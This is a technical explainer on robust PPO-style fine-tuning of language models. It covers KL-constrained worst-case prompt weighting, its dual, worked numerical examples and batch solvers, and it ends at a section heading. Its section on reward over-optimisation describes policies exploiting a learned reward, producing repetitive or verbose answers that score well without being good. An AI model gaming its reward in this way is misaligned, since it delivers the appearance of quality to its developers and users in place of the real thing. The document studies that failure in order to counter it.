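# PPO-based robust policy optimisation for language models: KL-constrained worst cases, their duals and their solvers

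## What PPO optimises in language models and what can go wrong

Robust policy optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model so that it still performs acceptably when conditions differ from those its developers estimated. Ordinary fine-tuning by reinforcement learning maximises the average score, under one learned measure of quality, over one fixed collection of prompts. The robust version maximises the worst average that an imagined adversary could cause by altering the prompts or the scores within a set limit. Most of the methods start from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 reinforcement-learning algorithm, or a close relative, and change the inputs to its updates.

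### From preferences to an objective

A language model generates a response y to a prompt x one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the conditional distribution π is called a policy. Training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, and a frozen copy of that model, π0, serves as the reference policy.

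Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example pair. Asked about the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. A reward model r(x, y), typically a language model with a single number as its output, condenses many such choices into scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

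P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Fitting selects the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Those choices are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The data also determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. This is harmless in ordinary training but a problem for an adversary that searches for low-scoring prompts.

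With a prompt distribution P and a reward model in hand, the standard objective is

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))], with x drawn from P and y from π.

The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy π0, and the policy KL coefficient β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. For each prompt, the ideal solution has a closed form, π(y|x) proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). At β = 0.05, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is e², about 7.4, times what it is under π0, so small errors in the reward can move the policy far from π0.

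### KL divergence in numbers

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes: KL(Q‖P) is the sum over outcomes of Q · ln(Q/P). Suppose developers estimate that 90 per cent of prompts arrive in English and 10 per cent in Spanish (P), while the real mix is 70 and 30 (Q). Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154.

KL is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Swapping the two distributions changes the value to 0.116, so KL is not a distance in the everyday sense.

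A KL ball of radius ρ around P contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) at most ρ. In the example, a radius of 0.01 allows Spanish shares up to about 14.5 per cent, and a radius of 0.154 allows shares up to 30 per cent. If P gives an outcome zero probability, KL(Q‖P) is infinite for any Q that gives it positive probability, so an adversary restricted to the ball can reweight the outcomes possible under P but cannot add new ones.

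### One PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO was attractive because it could take several gradient steps on each batch of samples without changing the policy abruptly. In each round of PPO on a language model, the current policy, denoted π_old throughout the round, first generates responses to a batch of prompts.

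The reward model gives each finished response one number. The implementation that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) documents adds that number to the last token's reward only. From every token's reward, it subtracts β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under π0. The sum of the subtracted terms over a response is a one-sample estimate of the KL penalty. That implementation fixed β at 0.05, or at 0.0325 with larger reward models.

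The trainer then needs an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline prediction. In PPO, the baseline comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come at each position. In its simplest form, the advantage A is the reward that followed minus that prediction.

The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, within limits. Let u be the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under π_old, so that u starts at 1. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

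min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip(·) cuts u off at the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. Take A = 1. Once u passes 1.2, the term stays at 1.2 and its gradient is zero, so there is nothing to gain from pushing the token further. If u has instead fallen to 0.5, perhaps as a side effect of other tokens' updates, the term is 0.5 and the gradient still pulls it back up. For A = −1 the gradient vanishes once u drops below 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive to overshoot but leaves corrections alone. After a few passes over the batch the updated policy becomes the new π_old and the round starts again.

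Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on the update, 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty used instead of clipping. The networks were tiny, and the ranking may not carry over to language models, but the damage from unlimited updates explains why nearly every later method keeps the clip.

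### What GRPO changes

The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it must learn token-by-token predictions from a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, 64 in that work, and each response's advantage is its reward standardised within the group:

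A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The clipped ratio stays, and the KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. Below, "PPO-style update" refers to both algorithms.

Standardising rewards has side effects that matter for robustness. Suppose four responses to a maths problem earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. If two are correct, each of those gets an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 1.73, and if none are, all four advantages are zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the resulting bias towards prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and notes that variants that don't divide by the standard deviation may under-use problems where a rare success carries most of the information. GRPO therefore reweights prompts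 even without an adversary. If an adversary puts all its weight on problems the model never solves, the reward supplies no gradient.

### Three different uses of KL

KL divergence, or a substitute for it, occurs in three places in robust PPO-style training, and papers often reuse the same letters for them.

| Use | What it compares | What it restrains | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the policy | Current policy and frozen reference policy | Drift over the whole of training | β |
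| Limit on one update | Updated policy and the policy that wrote the batch | The size of a single step | ε, or an explicit KL limit |
| Adversary's ball | Adversary's distribution Q and the estimate P | How bad a case the adversary may choose | radius ρ, with temperature λ as its dual variable |

PPO's limit on each update comes from its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, which put a hard cap on KL(π_old‖π). Because π_old changes during training, many small updates can still move the policy far from π0. The penalty on the policy, weighted by β, prevents this, but it is averaged over the estimated prompt distribution P, so a policy can stay close to π0 on those prompts and still do badly on a different mix. Raising either β or ρ, the radius of the adversary's ball, makes training more cautious, but only the ball addresses errors in P.

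### Two failures that motivate robustness

The standard objective weights each kind of prompt by its frequency. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, over 96 per cent of the training tasks were in English. Among the customer prompts used for its reward model, 45.6 per cent asked for open-ended generation and 1.9 per cent for extracting information. A policy could therefore become much worse at extraction with little change in its average score.

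Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, report a case of prompt shift. They trained Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics samples. With ordinary PPO, it solved 73.2 per cent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but 65.6 per cent of the same problems in Spanish. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave 61.4 and 63.6 per cent, so PPO's lead was 11.8 points in English but only 2.0 in Spanish. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two-point difference may be noise, though the contrast with English is large. A KL ball around the training prompts contains only reweightings of them, so if none are in Spanish, a robust method can help only indirectly, by strengthening skills that transfer.

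The other failure, reward over-optimisation, concerns the score. The reward model is a proxy, and a policy that pursues it hard enough finds responses that score well without being good. Repetitive, verbose or stylistically exaggerated answers are common symptoms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its verdicts to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against the proxies, mostly with PPO and no KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold curve under reinforcement learning fitted

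R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), beyond which further optimisation does harm. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

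Because gold reward eventually falls, the proxy's errors must be worse where optimisation leads. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would grow more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is little guide to its accuracy in the regions that optimisation reaches. This is the main argument for optimising against a pessimistic reward instead of the estimated one.

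Later work found the same pattern outside PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can be optimised with a given amount of data. In their model, with M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. With ten times the data, only about 2.3 nats of extra divergence are worthwhile. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion fitted the law closely. These experiments picked the best of many samples or tilted the policy towards high scores instead of using PPO, so the constants may differ for PPO.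 The logarithmic dependence on M suggests that collecting more preferences will not by itself eliminate over-optimisation.

### What an adversary may disturb

In classical robust control the usual worry is the dynamics: a robot's controller must work even if friction or mass differs from the simulator's. Text generation has little room for this. In *From r to Q* (2024) the next state is simply the old text with the chosen token appended, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) likewise describes the transitions as usually known and deterministic. When the whole response counts as a single action, as in one of the formulations in *CPGD* (2025), single-turn training has no transitions to model at all. Uncertain dynamics return once a user or an external tool replies in the middle of an episode. In single-turn training the adversary has other targets:

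- The prompt distribution. The adversary shifts probability towards prompts on which the policy does badly. For a KL ball, a dual formula with one unknown, λ, makes this worst case computable.
- The weights of groups of prompts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort prompts by how often the current model solves them and let an adversary weight the resulting bins. Its ambiguity set is every possible weighting of the bins, softened by an entropy term, and not a KL ball around the estimated mix. These groups of prompts have nothing to do with GRPO's groups of responses to one prompt.
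- Segments of a response. Jin and colleagues cut responses at tokens to which the model gave low probability, then let the adversary emphasise the segments with the highest loss, using a KL ball in one version and a chi-squared ball in another.
- The reward. The adversary replaces the learned reward with a less favourable one that the preference data do not rule out; averaging an ensemble of reward models is a milder precaution against the same error.

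## The worst case inside a KL ball and its dual

An adversary that reweights prompts, response segments or candidate rewards faces the same optimisation problem each time, so one derivation covers them all. Prompts make the easiest example. Let V(x) be the policy's value on prompt x: its average reward there, minus the penalty for drifting from π0. Ordinary training maximises the average of V under the estimated distribution P. Training against a KL ball maximises

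min over Q of E_Q[V], subject to KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ,

where E_Q denotes the average under Q. With 50,000 prompts Q has 50,000 entries, and the trainer would have to repeat the search after every policy update. Duality replaces the search with the choice of a single number, the temperature λ.

The result comes from operations research. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) derives duals for a family of divergences when the set of outcomes is finite. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) derives the KL dual for general distributions, discrete or continuous.

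### From the constraint to one number

The first step attaches a price λ ≥ 0 to the constraint, which gives the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = E_Q[V] + λ · (KL(Q‖P) − ρ).

For any Q inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at most E_Q[V]. Minimising L over all distributions, inside the ball or not, therefore gives a lower bound on the true worst case. Every λ gives such a bound, and the highest is the best.

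To compute the bound for a given λ > 0, let Z = E_P[exp(−V/λ)] and define a tilted distribution

Q_λ(x) = P(x) · exp(−V(x)/λ) / Z.

Substituting Q_λ into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every Q,

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) + E_Q[V]/λ + ln Z.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging,

E_Q[V] + λ · KL(Q‖P) = −λ · ln Z + λ · KL(Q‖Q_λ).

Only the last term on the right depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The minimum is therefore −λ · ln Z, and Q_λ is the only distribution that reaches it. This fact is known as the Gibbs variational principle. Subtracting λρ and choosing the best λ gives the dual:

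worst-case value = sup over λ > 0 of { −λ · ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) states the dual in this reward form. At the best λ, the entries of Q_λ are the worst-case weights. If prompt A's value is lower than prompt B's by λ, the adversary multiplies A's probability relative to B's by e, about 2.7. When the temperature λ is small, even small differences in value therefore change the weights a lot.

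### Why the bound is exact

So far the argument shows only that the dual is a lower bound. Write g(λ) for the expression in braces. Differentiating it gives a simple slope:

g′(λ) = KL(Q_λ‖P) − ρ.

Raising λ moves Q_λ closer to P, so the slope falls as λ grows. If the slope is zero at some λ*, then Q_λ* lies exactly on the edge of the ball, so the adversary may choose it. The bracket in the Lagrangian is also zero there, so the bound equals E_Q[V] at Q = Q_λ*. Since an allowed distribution attains the lower bound, there is no duality gap. Hu and Hong prove strong duality this way, by exhibiting such a pair of λ and Q.

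Jin and colleagues treat the finitely many segments in a batch as the outcomes and rely instead on Slater's condition, under which a convex problem with a point strictly inside the KL ball has no duality gap. The condition applies because the objective is linear in Q, the KL constraint is convex in Q, and P lies strictly inside the ball whenever ρ > 0. Both proofs concern the adversary's problem for a fixed policy, where the values V are constants. The outer problem of improving a neural network's parameters is still as non-convex as in ordinary PPO.

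The slope also gives a way to solve for λ. λ is too small when KL(Q_λ‖P) exceeds ρ and too large when the divergence is below ρ, so bisection finds the answer in a few dozen steps. Each step takes little compute once the values are known, though estimating the dual from a small batch introduces additional errors.

The argument has one exception, which occurs when ρ is at least ln(1/κ), where κ is the probability that P gives to the lowest value of V. As λ shrinks towards zero, Q_λ concentrates on the outcomes with that value, and its divergence from P approaches ln(1/κ). The adversary can therefore put all its probability on those outcomes without leaving the KL ball. No positive λ brings the slope to zero, so the supremum lies at the limit λ → 0, and the worst case is the minimum of V. Hu and Hong prove that λ = 0 is optimal exactly when this condition holds.

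### Four prompts

Take four equally likely prompts on which the policy's values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, bisection gives λ ≈ 0.888. The four exponentials exp(−V/λ) are then about 0.324, 0.406, 0.509 and 1, with a sum of 2.240. Dividing each by the sum gives worst-case weights of 0.145, 0.181, 0.227 and 0.446. Their divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.100, as it should be, and the worst-case value is

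0.145 · 1.0 + 0.181 · 0.8 + 0.227 · 0.6 + 0.446 · 0 ≈ 0.426.

The dual expression gives the same value, −0.888 · ln(2.240/4) − 0.0888 ≈ 0.426. It is fairly flat near its peak, falling to 0.425 at λ = 1, 0.396 at λ = 0.5 and 0.364 at λ = 2. Because the worst case is the peak value, a badly chosen λ can only make the estimate too pessimistic, provided that the average under P is exact.

| Radius ρ | λ | Weight on the failed prompt | Worst-case value | Small-radius formula (below) |
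|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 0.309 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| 0.1 | 0.888 | 0.446 | 0.426 | 0.433 |
| 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.715 | 0.209 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.908 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.023 |

In the last row, the adversary puts all the probability on the failed prompt. That prompt has a nominal probability of 1/4, so the threshold is ln 4, and increasing the radius further changes nothing. The threshold depends on the share of prompts with the lowest value, not on their number. If a quarter of 50,000 prompts score 0, a radius of ln 4 still lets the adversary put all the probability on those prompts.

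### Losses, and a temperature fixed in advance

Many papers minimise a loss ℓ instead of maximising a value. Setting ℓ = −V turns the formula over:

worst-case loss = inf over λ > 0 of { λ · ln E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ },

with weights proportional to P · exp(ℓ/λ). Hu and Hong derived the result in this form. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same kind of worst case, with P the distribution of preference data and ℓ the loss on one comparison. Jin and colleagues write the dual in terms of η = 1/λ, so a large η in their paper means a strong adversary. Hu and Hong use η for the radius.

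A more consequential difference lies in which quantity the developer fixes. In the constrained form used so far, the developer sets ρ, and λ follows from the values. The penalised form fixes λ and drops the radius:

min over Q of { E_Q[V] + λ · KL(Q‖P) } = −λ · ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)].

This quantity is the entropic risk measure, and the Gibbs step alone proves the equality. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) apply it to an uncertain reward in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. For simplicity, they set the adversary's λ equal to the policy KL coefficient β, but they note that the two serve different purposes and need not match. In the four-prompt example with λ = 0.888, the penalised value is 0.515, which is the worst-case value of 0.426 plus the adversary's KL penalty of λ · 0.1.

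For one policy and a matching pair of λ and ρ, the fixed-λ and fixed-ρ forms give identical weights, but they can differ once the values change. If a change in reward scaling halves all four values, the form with ρ fixed at 0.1 also halves λ, and the weights stay the same. With λ fixed at 0.888, the weight on the failed prompt drops from 0.446 to 0.342, and the adversary's divergence from P falls from 0.1 to 0.024. Fixing λ therefore requires keeping the reward scale steady. With ρ fixed, however, the adversary uses all the divergence it is allowed even when the values differ only by noise, so it may reweight prompts needlessly near the end of training.

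Preference data do not determine the reward offsets between prompts, and neither form corrects for these arbitrary offsets. Adding the same constant to every value does not change the weights, but subtracting 1 from the rewards on the first prompt only would make the adversary treat the policy's best prompt as one of its two worst.

### Small radii penalise spread

When λ is large, the exponential in the dual is close to a low-order polynomial. Hahami and colleagues give the expansion

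−λ · ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)] = μ − σ²/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …,

where μ, σ² and κ₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment of V under P. Very large λ leaves the mean. Keeping the first two terms and subtracting λρ gives μ − σ²/(2λ) − λρ, which is highest at λ = √(σ²/(2ρ)). Substituting that back,

worst-case value ≈ μ − √(2ρσ²).

In the example, σ² = (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.36)/4 = 0.14. At ρ = 0.1 the formula gives a worst case of 0.6 − √0.028 ≈ 0.433, against an exact 0.426, and λ ≈ 0.837, against an exact 0.888. The estimate of the worst case is slightly too high because the values have a long tail on the low side, which makes κ₃ negative. At ρ = ln 4 the formula fails because it gives a result below the lowest prompt value. Hu and Hong show that the formula is exact at every radius when V follows a normal distribution. The worst case is then another normal distribution with the same variance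 and a lower mean.

Training against a small KL ball therefore trades some average performance for less variation across prompts. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) explains worst-case optimisation in general as this trade-off. Each ambiguity set implies its own measure of spread, and the radius sets how much average performance to give up to reduce it. For KL and other smooth divergences, the measure is the standard deviation, and the reduction in value grows with the square root of the radius. Very small balls therefore lower the value more than their radius suggests. In the example, a radius of 0.01 already lowers it by 0.054, and a radius ten times larger lowers it by only about three times as much.

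Ben-Tal and colleagues suggest a statistical way to choose ρ. If P comes from N observed prompts sorted into m kinds, the true mix lies inside the ball with probability of about 95 per cent when ρ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. For four kinds and 1,000 prompts, that is 7.81/2,000 ≈ 0.004. A radius of 0.1 would match the sampling error of only 39 prompts. In practice developers worry more about users changing than about sampling error, and the rule does not estimate how far users will drift. Gotoh and colleagues object that a conventional confidence level may be unrelated to good performance on new data. They prefer to plot average performance against sensitivity for a range of radii and choose a radius from the curve.

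### Pass-or-fail rewards

If V can only be 1 or 0, the KL ball loses much of its purpose. The average inside the dual then depends on a single number, the failure rate f under P:

E_P[exp(−V/λ)] = f + (1 − f) · exp(−1/λ).

The worst-case failure rate increases with f. At ρ = 0.1, a failure rate of 10 per cent becomes about 26 per cent in the worst case, and 20 per cent becomes about 40. The policy with the fewest failures on average therefore also has the fewest in the worst case. Hu and Hong prove this for any radius small enough that the adversary cannot raise the best policy's failure rate to 100 per cent.

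The result applies to reasoning tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. An adversary that reweights individual answers inside a KL ball cannot change which policy is best, although it can change the course of training. An adversary that reweights prompts can also change which policy is best, because a policy's success rate on a prompt may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A policy that solves each of four prompts 60 per cent of the time has the same average success rate as the policy in the example, but its worst case stays at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.426.

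### Chi-squared and total variation sets

KL belongs to a family known as φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio t = Q/P under P. For KL, φ(t) = t · ln t − t + 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues give one dual for the whole family:

worst-case value = sup over λ ≥ 0 and η of { −η − λρ − λ · E_P[φ*(−(V + η)/λ)] },

where φ*, the conjugate of φ, is the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0, for a given s. The extra unknown η ensures that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1. For KL, φ*(s) = e^s − 1, and setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ · ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)]. Substituting this back recovers the one-parameter dual. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) performs the same elimination. With most other divergences η has no such simple formula, so part of KL's popularity is a matter of convenience.

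The chi-squared set uses φ(t) = (t − 1)². For this set Jin and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a mean and a standard deviation. In terms of values it reads

worst-case value ≥ μ − √ρ · σ.

The proof takes two lines. Since the ratios Q/P average 1 under P, E_Q[V] − μ equals the average under P of (Q/P − 1)(V − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that average is at most √ρ · σ. The adversary reaches the bound with the weights

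Q(x) = P(x) · (1 − √ρ · (V(x) − μ)/σ),

provided that none of them is negative. In the four-prompt example the condition holds up to a radius of 0.875, at which point the weight on the best prompt reaches zero. At larger radii the true worst case is milder than the bound. A trainer that keeps using the formula anyway gives the best outcomes negative weight, and the gradient then pushes the policy to do worse on them. Jin and colleagues train on the formula in loss form with ρ = 0.1, where this happens to any segment whose loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the average. KL weights are exponentials and cannot turn negative.

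The total variation set uses φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, and its radius is the amount of probability that the adversary may move. The adversary does best by moving mass from the highest-valued outcomes to the lowest. With a radius of 0.1 in the example, the best prompt's weight falls to 0.15, the failed prompt's rises to 0.35, and the two in the middle keep 0.25 each. The value drops by 0.1 · (1.0 − 0) to 0.5. The relevant spread is the range from best to worst, as Gotoh and colleagues show. For small radii, the loss grows in proportion to the radius instead of its square root. The adversary's choice depends on the extremes, so a single mis-scored prompt can decide where the mass goes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly uses this set, both for fitting the reward model and for the worst prompt distribution.

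| Set and radius | Weights on the four prompts | Worst-case value | Highest share for a group that P puts at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.1 | 0.145, 0.181, 0.227, 0.446 | 0.426 | 3.7 per cent |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 0.130, 0.190, 0.250, 0.429 | 0.433 | 1.5 per cent |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 0.150, 0.250, 0.250, 0.350 | 0.500 | 10.1 per cent |

The table pairs a KL radius of 0.1 with a chi-squared radius of 0.2 because, for small shifts, KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence. The same radius therefore allows a stronger adversary under KL than under chi-squared. Jin and colleagues ran their KL version at 0.01 and their chi-squared version at 0.1. To first order, the adversary can worsen the mean by 0.14 standard deviations in the KL version and 0.32 in the chi-squared version, so any difference between their results reflects the strength of the adversary as well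 as the shape of the set. Radii also depend on how each paper defines the divergence. Mandal and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared divergence, which halves the radius of a given set, while Ben-Tal and colleagues leave the ½ out of total variation, which doubles it.

The last column shows how much the sets differ on rare prompts. Total variation can multiply the share of a very rare group a hundredfold, though it seems mild in the four-prompt example. KL at this radius gives less protection to a developer who fears that a rare kind of request will suddenly become common, and chi-squared gives the least.

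### What no KL ball can reach

However large its radius, a KL ball contains no distribution that puts probability on prompts with zero probability under P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, shows that when φ(t) grows faster than linearly, as it does for KL and the chi-squared set above, putting probability on such an outcome makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, φ grows linearly, so the divergence stays finite.

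That freedom is hard to use, since a trainer cannot compute V for prompts it does not have. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm draws a batch and chooses weights for the prompts in it, so it also only reweights the data. Wasserstein sets limit the average distance that probability moves between outcomes, so they can allow distributions that give probability to neighbours of the observed prompts.

The same limit applies to rewards. If P is a uniform distribution over the scores of five reward models, the worst case can't fall below the lowest of the five, whatever the radius. If all five models fail to penalise the same flaw, the worst case doesn't penalise it either. The mean-minus-variance shortcut can fall below the lowest score, but Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores has a mean that low.

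A KL ball can also react too strongly to outcomes that P does contain. Hu and Hong prove that if losses have a heavy upper tail, meaning that E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ, the worst-case loss is infinite however small the radius. The worst-case loss over a finite batch is always finite, but a few extreme losses can dominate it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) warns that KL sets raise the weight of high-loss samples and may overfit to outliers. A mislabelled prompt with a very low score gains as much weight as a prompt with an equally low score that exposes a real weakness of the policy.

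## Estimating the dual and its gradient from small batches

The dual assumes that every prompt's value is known. In training, only a batch of perhaps a few hundred prompts is available, with one or several sampled responses to each. Updating the policy's parameters θ from this batch requires a gradient, a way to find λ, and some care over errors that ordinary averages do not have.

### A weighted policy gradient

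Let V_θ(x) be the policy's value on prompt x, as before, and let F(θ) be the worst-case value, which is the maximum of g(λ, θ) = −λ · ln E_P[exp(−V_θ/λ)] − λρ over λ. When θ changes, the best λ* changes too, so the chain rule gives two terms:

∇F = ∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂λ) · dλ*/dθ.

At the best λ the slope ∂g/∂λ is zero, and the second term disappears. Differentiating what remains gives

∇F(θ) = E_P[exp(−V_θ/λ*) · ∇V_θ] / E_P[exp(−V_θ/λ*)] = Σ Q*(x) · ∇V_θ(x),

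where Q* holds the worst-case weights. This is the envelope theorem, which in its min-max form goes by the name of Danskin's theorem. To first order the trainer can ignore how the adversary would react to the update. The theorem needs a unique worst-case distribution, and a KL ball supplies one whenever λ* is positive.

The policy gradient of a single prompt's value is ∇V_θ(x) = E_y[A(x, y) · ∇ ln π_θ(y|x)], where the advantage A includes the drift penalty. An adversary that chooses only prompts therefore changes the update only by multiplying each prompt's advantages by n · Q*(x), where n is the number of prompts. In the four-prompt example at ρ = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.58, 0.73, 0.91 and 1.79.

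GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so a multiplier applied to a prompt's rewards cancels out. The trainer must apply it to the advantages after standardisation instead. If the KL penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, it needs the same multiplier. In PPO's clipped term, the multiplier can be applied to the advantage or to the whole term, because scaling the advantage by a positive number scales the whole term. Mandal and colleagues tried scaling the rewards or advantages and scaling the policy loss, and found that scaling the rewards or advantages worked slightly better in initial experiments. The clipped terms are identical in the two versions, so the difference must come from other parts of training, such as the critic's targets or a later normalisation, or from noise.

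### Finding the weights

The most direct solver treats the batch as if it were the whole population and searches for λ by bisection:

```
input: estimated values v[1..n], radius ρ > 0
m ← number of entries equal to min(v)
if ρ ≥ ln(n/m):
    return weight 1/m on those entries, 0 on the rest
low ← 0;  high ← (max(v) − min(v)) / ρ
repeat 50 times:
    λ ← (low + high) / 2
    a[i] ← exp(−(v[i] − min(v)) / λ)     for every i
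    q[i] ← a[i] / sum(a)                 for every i
    if sum of q[i] · ln(n · q[i]) > ρ:   low ← λ
    else:                                high ← λ
return q
```

The trainer then multiplies the advantages for prompt i by n · q[i] and keeps the weights fixed for all of PPO's passes over the batch. The starting value of `high` comes from a lemma in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022; DRO is distributionally robust optimisation), which shows that the best λ cannot exceed the range of the losses divided by ρ. Fifty passes over a few hundred numbers take almost no compute compared with generating the responses. The weakness of the search is that it finds the exact answer for a batch that may not resemble the population.

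Fixing λ in advance makes even the search unnecessary, but the adversary's strength then changes with the scale of the values, as in the four-prompt example.

A third option learns λ by gradient steps. The worst-case value is a maximum over λ, so training can maximise over the policy and λ together instead of solving a min-max problem. After each batch, the trainer adds to λ a small multiple of KL(q‖uniform) − ρ, the slope derived earlier. This requires storing only one number, but λ lags behind when the values change quickly, and the gradients fluctuate sharply as λ nears zero. Levy, Carmon and colleagues warn in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) that the method is unstable for a chi-squared ball, and cite earlier experiments in which it failed to converge. Qi and colleagues, who work with KL, keep λ between a positive floor λ₀ and the upper limit from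 their lemma.

Qi and colleagues also borrow a running estimate of the normalising constant from earlier work. The exact weight on a prompt is exp(−V/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−V/λ) over the whole population. The other solvers replace Z with the batch's own average, so every batch receives the same total weight, even one made up entirely of easy prompts. Qi and colleagues instead replace Z with s, a moving average of the exponentials, and they smooth the gradients in the same way. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts score 0 and the rest score 1. At ρ = 0.1, λ is about 0.72 and the correct weights are 3.46 for a failed prompt and 0.87 for a solved one. In a batch of eight with one failure, normalising within the batch at that λ gives 2.90 and 0.73. An accurate s gives the correct weights in every batch.

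This is compositional optimisation, in which the objective is a function (here the logarithm) of an average. The method works with a batch of any constant size. The basic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach a point where the gradient is at most ε. An accelerated version needs about 1/ε³ but computes gradients at two parameter settings per step. Older primal-dual methods, which store a separate weight for each training example, reach similar rates, but their computation per step grows with the dataset. Storing the weights for 50,000 prompts takes little memory, but each weight becomes out of date until its prompt is sampled again. The moving average has a milder form of this problem because it mixes exponentials from older policies and older values of λ. If s is too small, every step is too large. The analysis also assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution, whereas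 in PPO the responses come from a policy that keeps changing.

Mandal and colleagues used the most general method, running cvxpy, an off-the-shelf convex optimisation package, on each minibatch. This works with any convex set but requires a separate optimisation for each minibatch. With total variation, the solution need not be unique. If two prompts tie for the lowest value, many weightings are equally bad, and the package returns one of them. A small change in the values can then move a lot of weight from one prompt to another.

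### Fixed temperatures in KLDPO and DRO-REBEL

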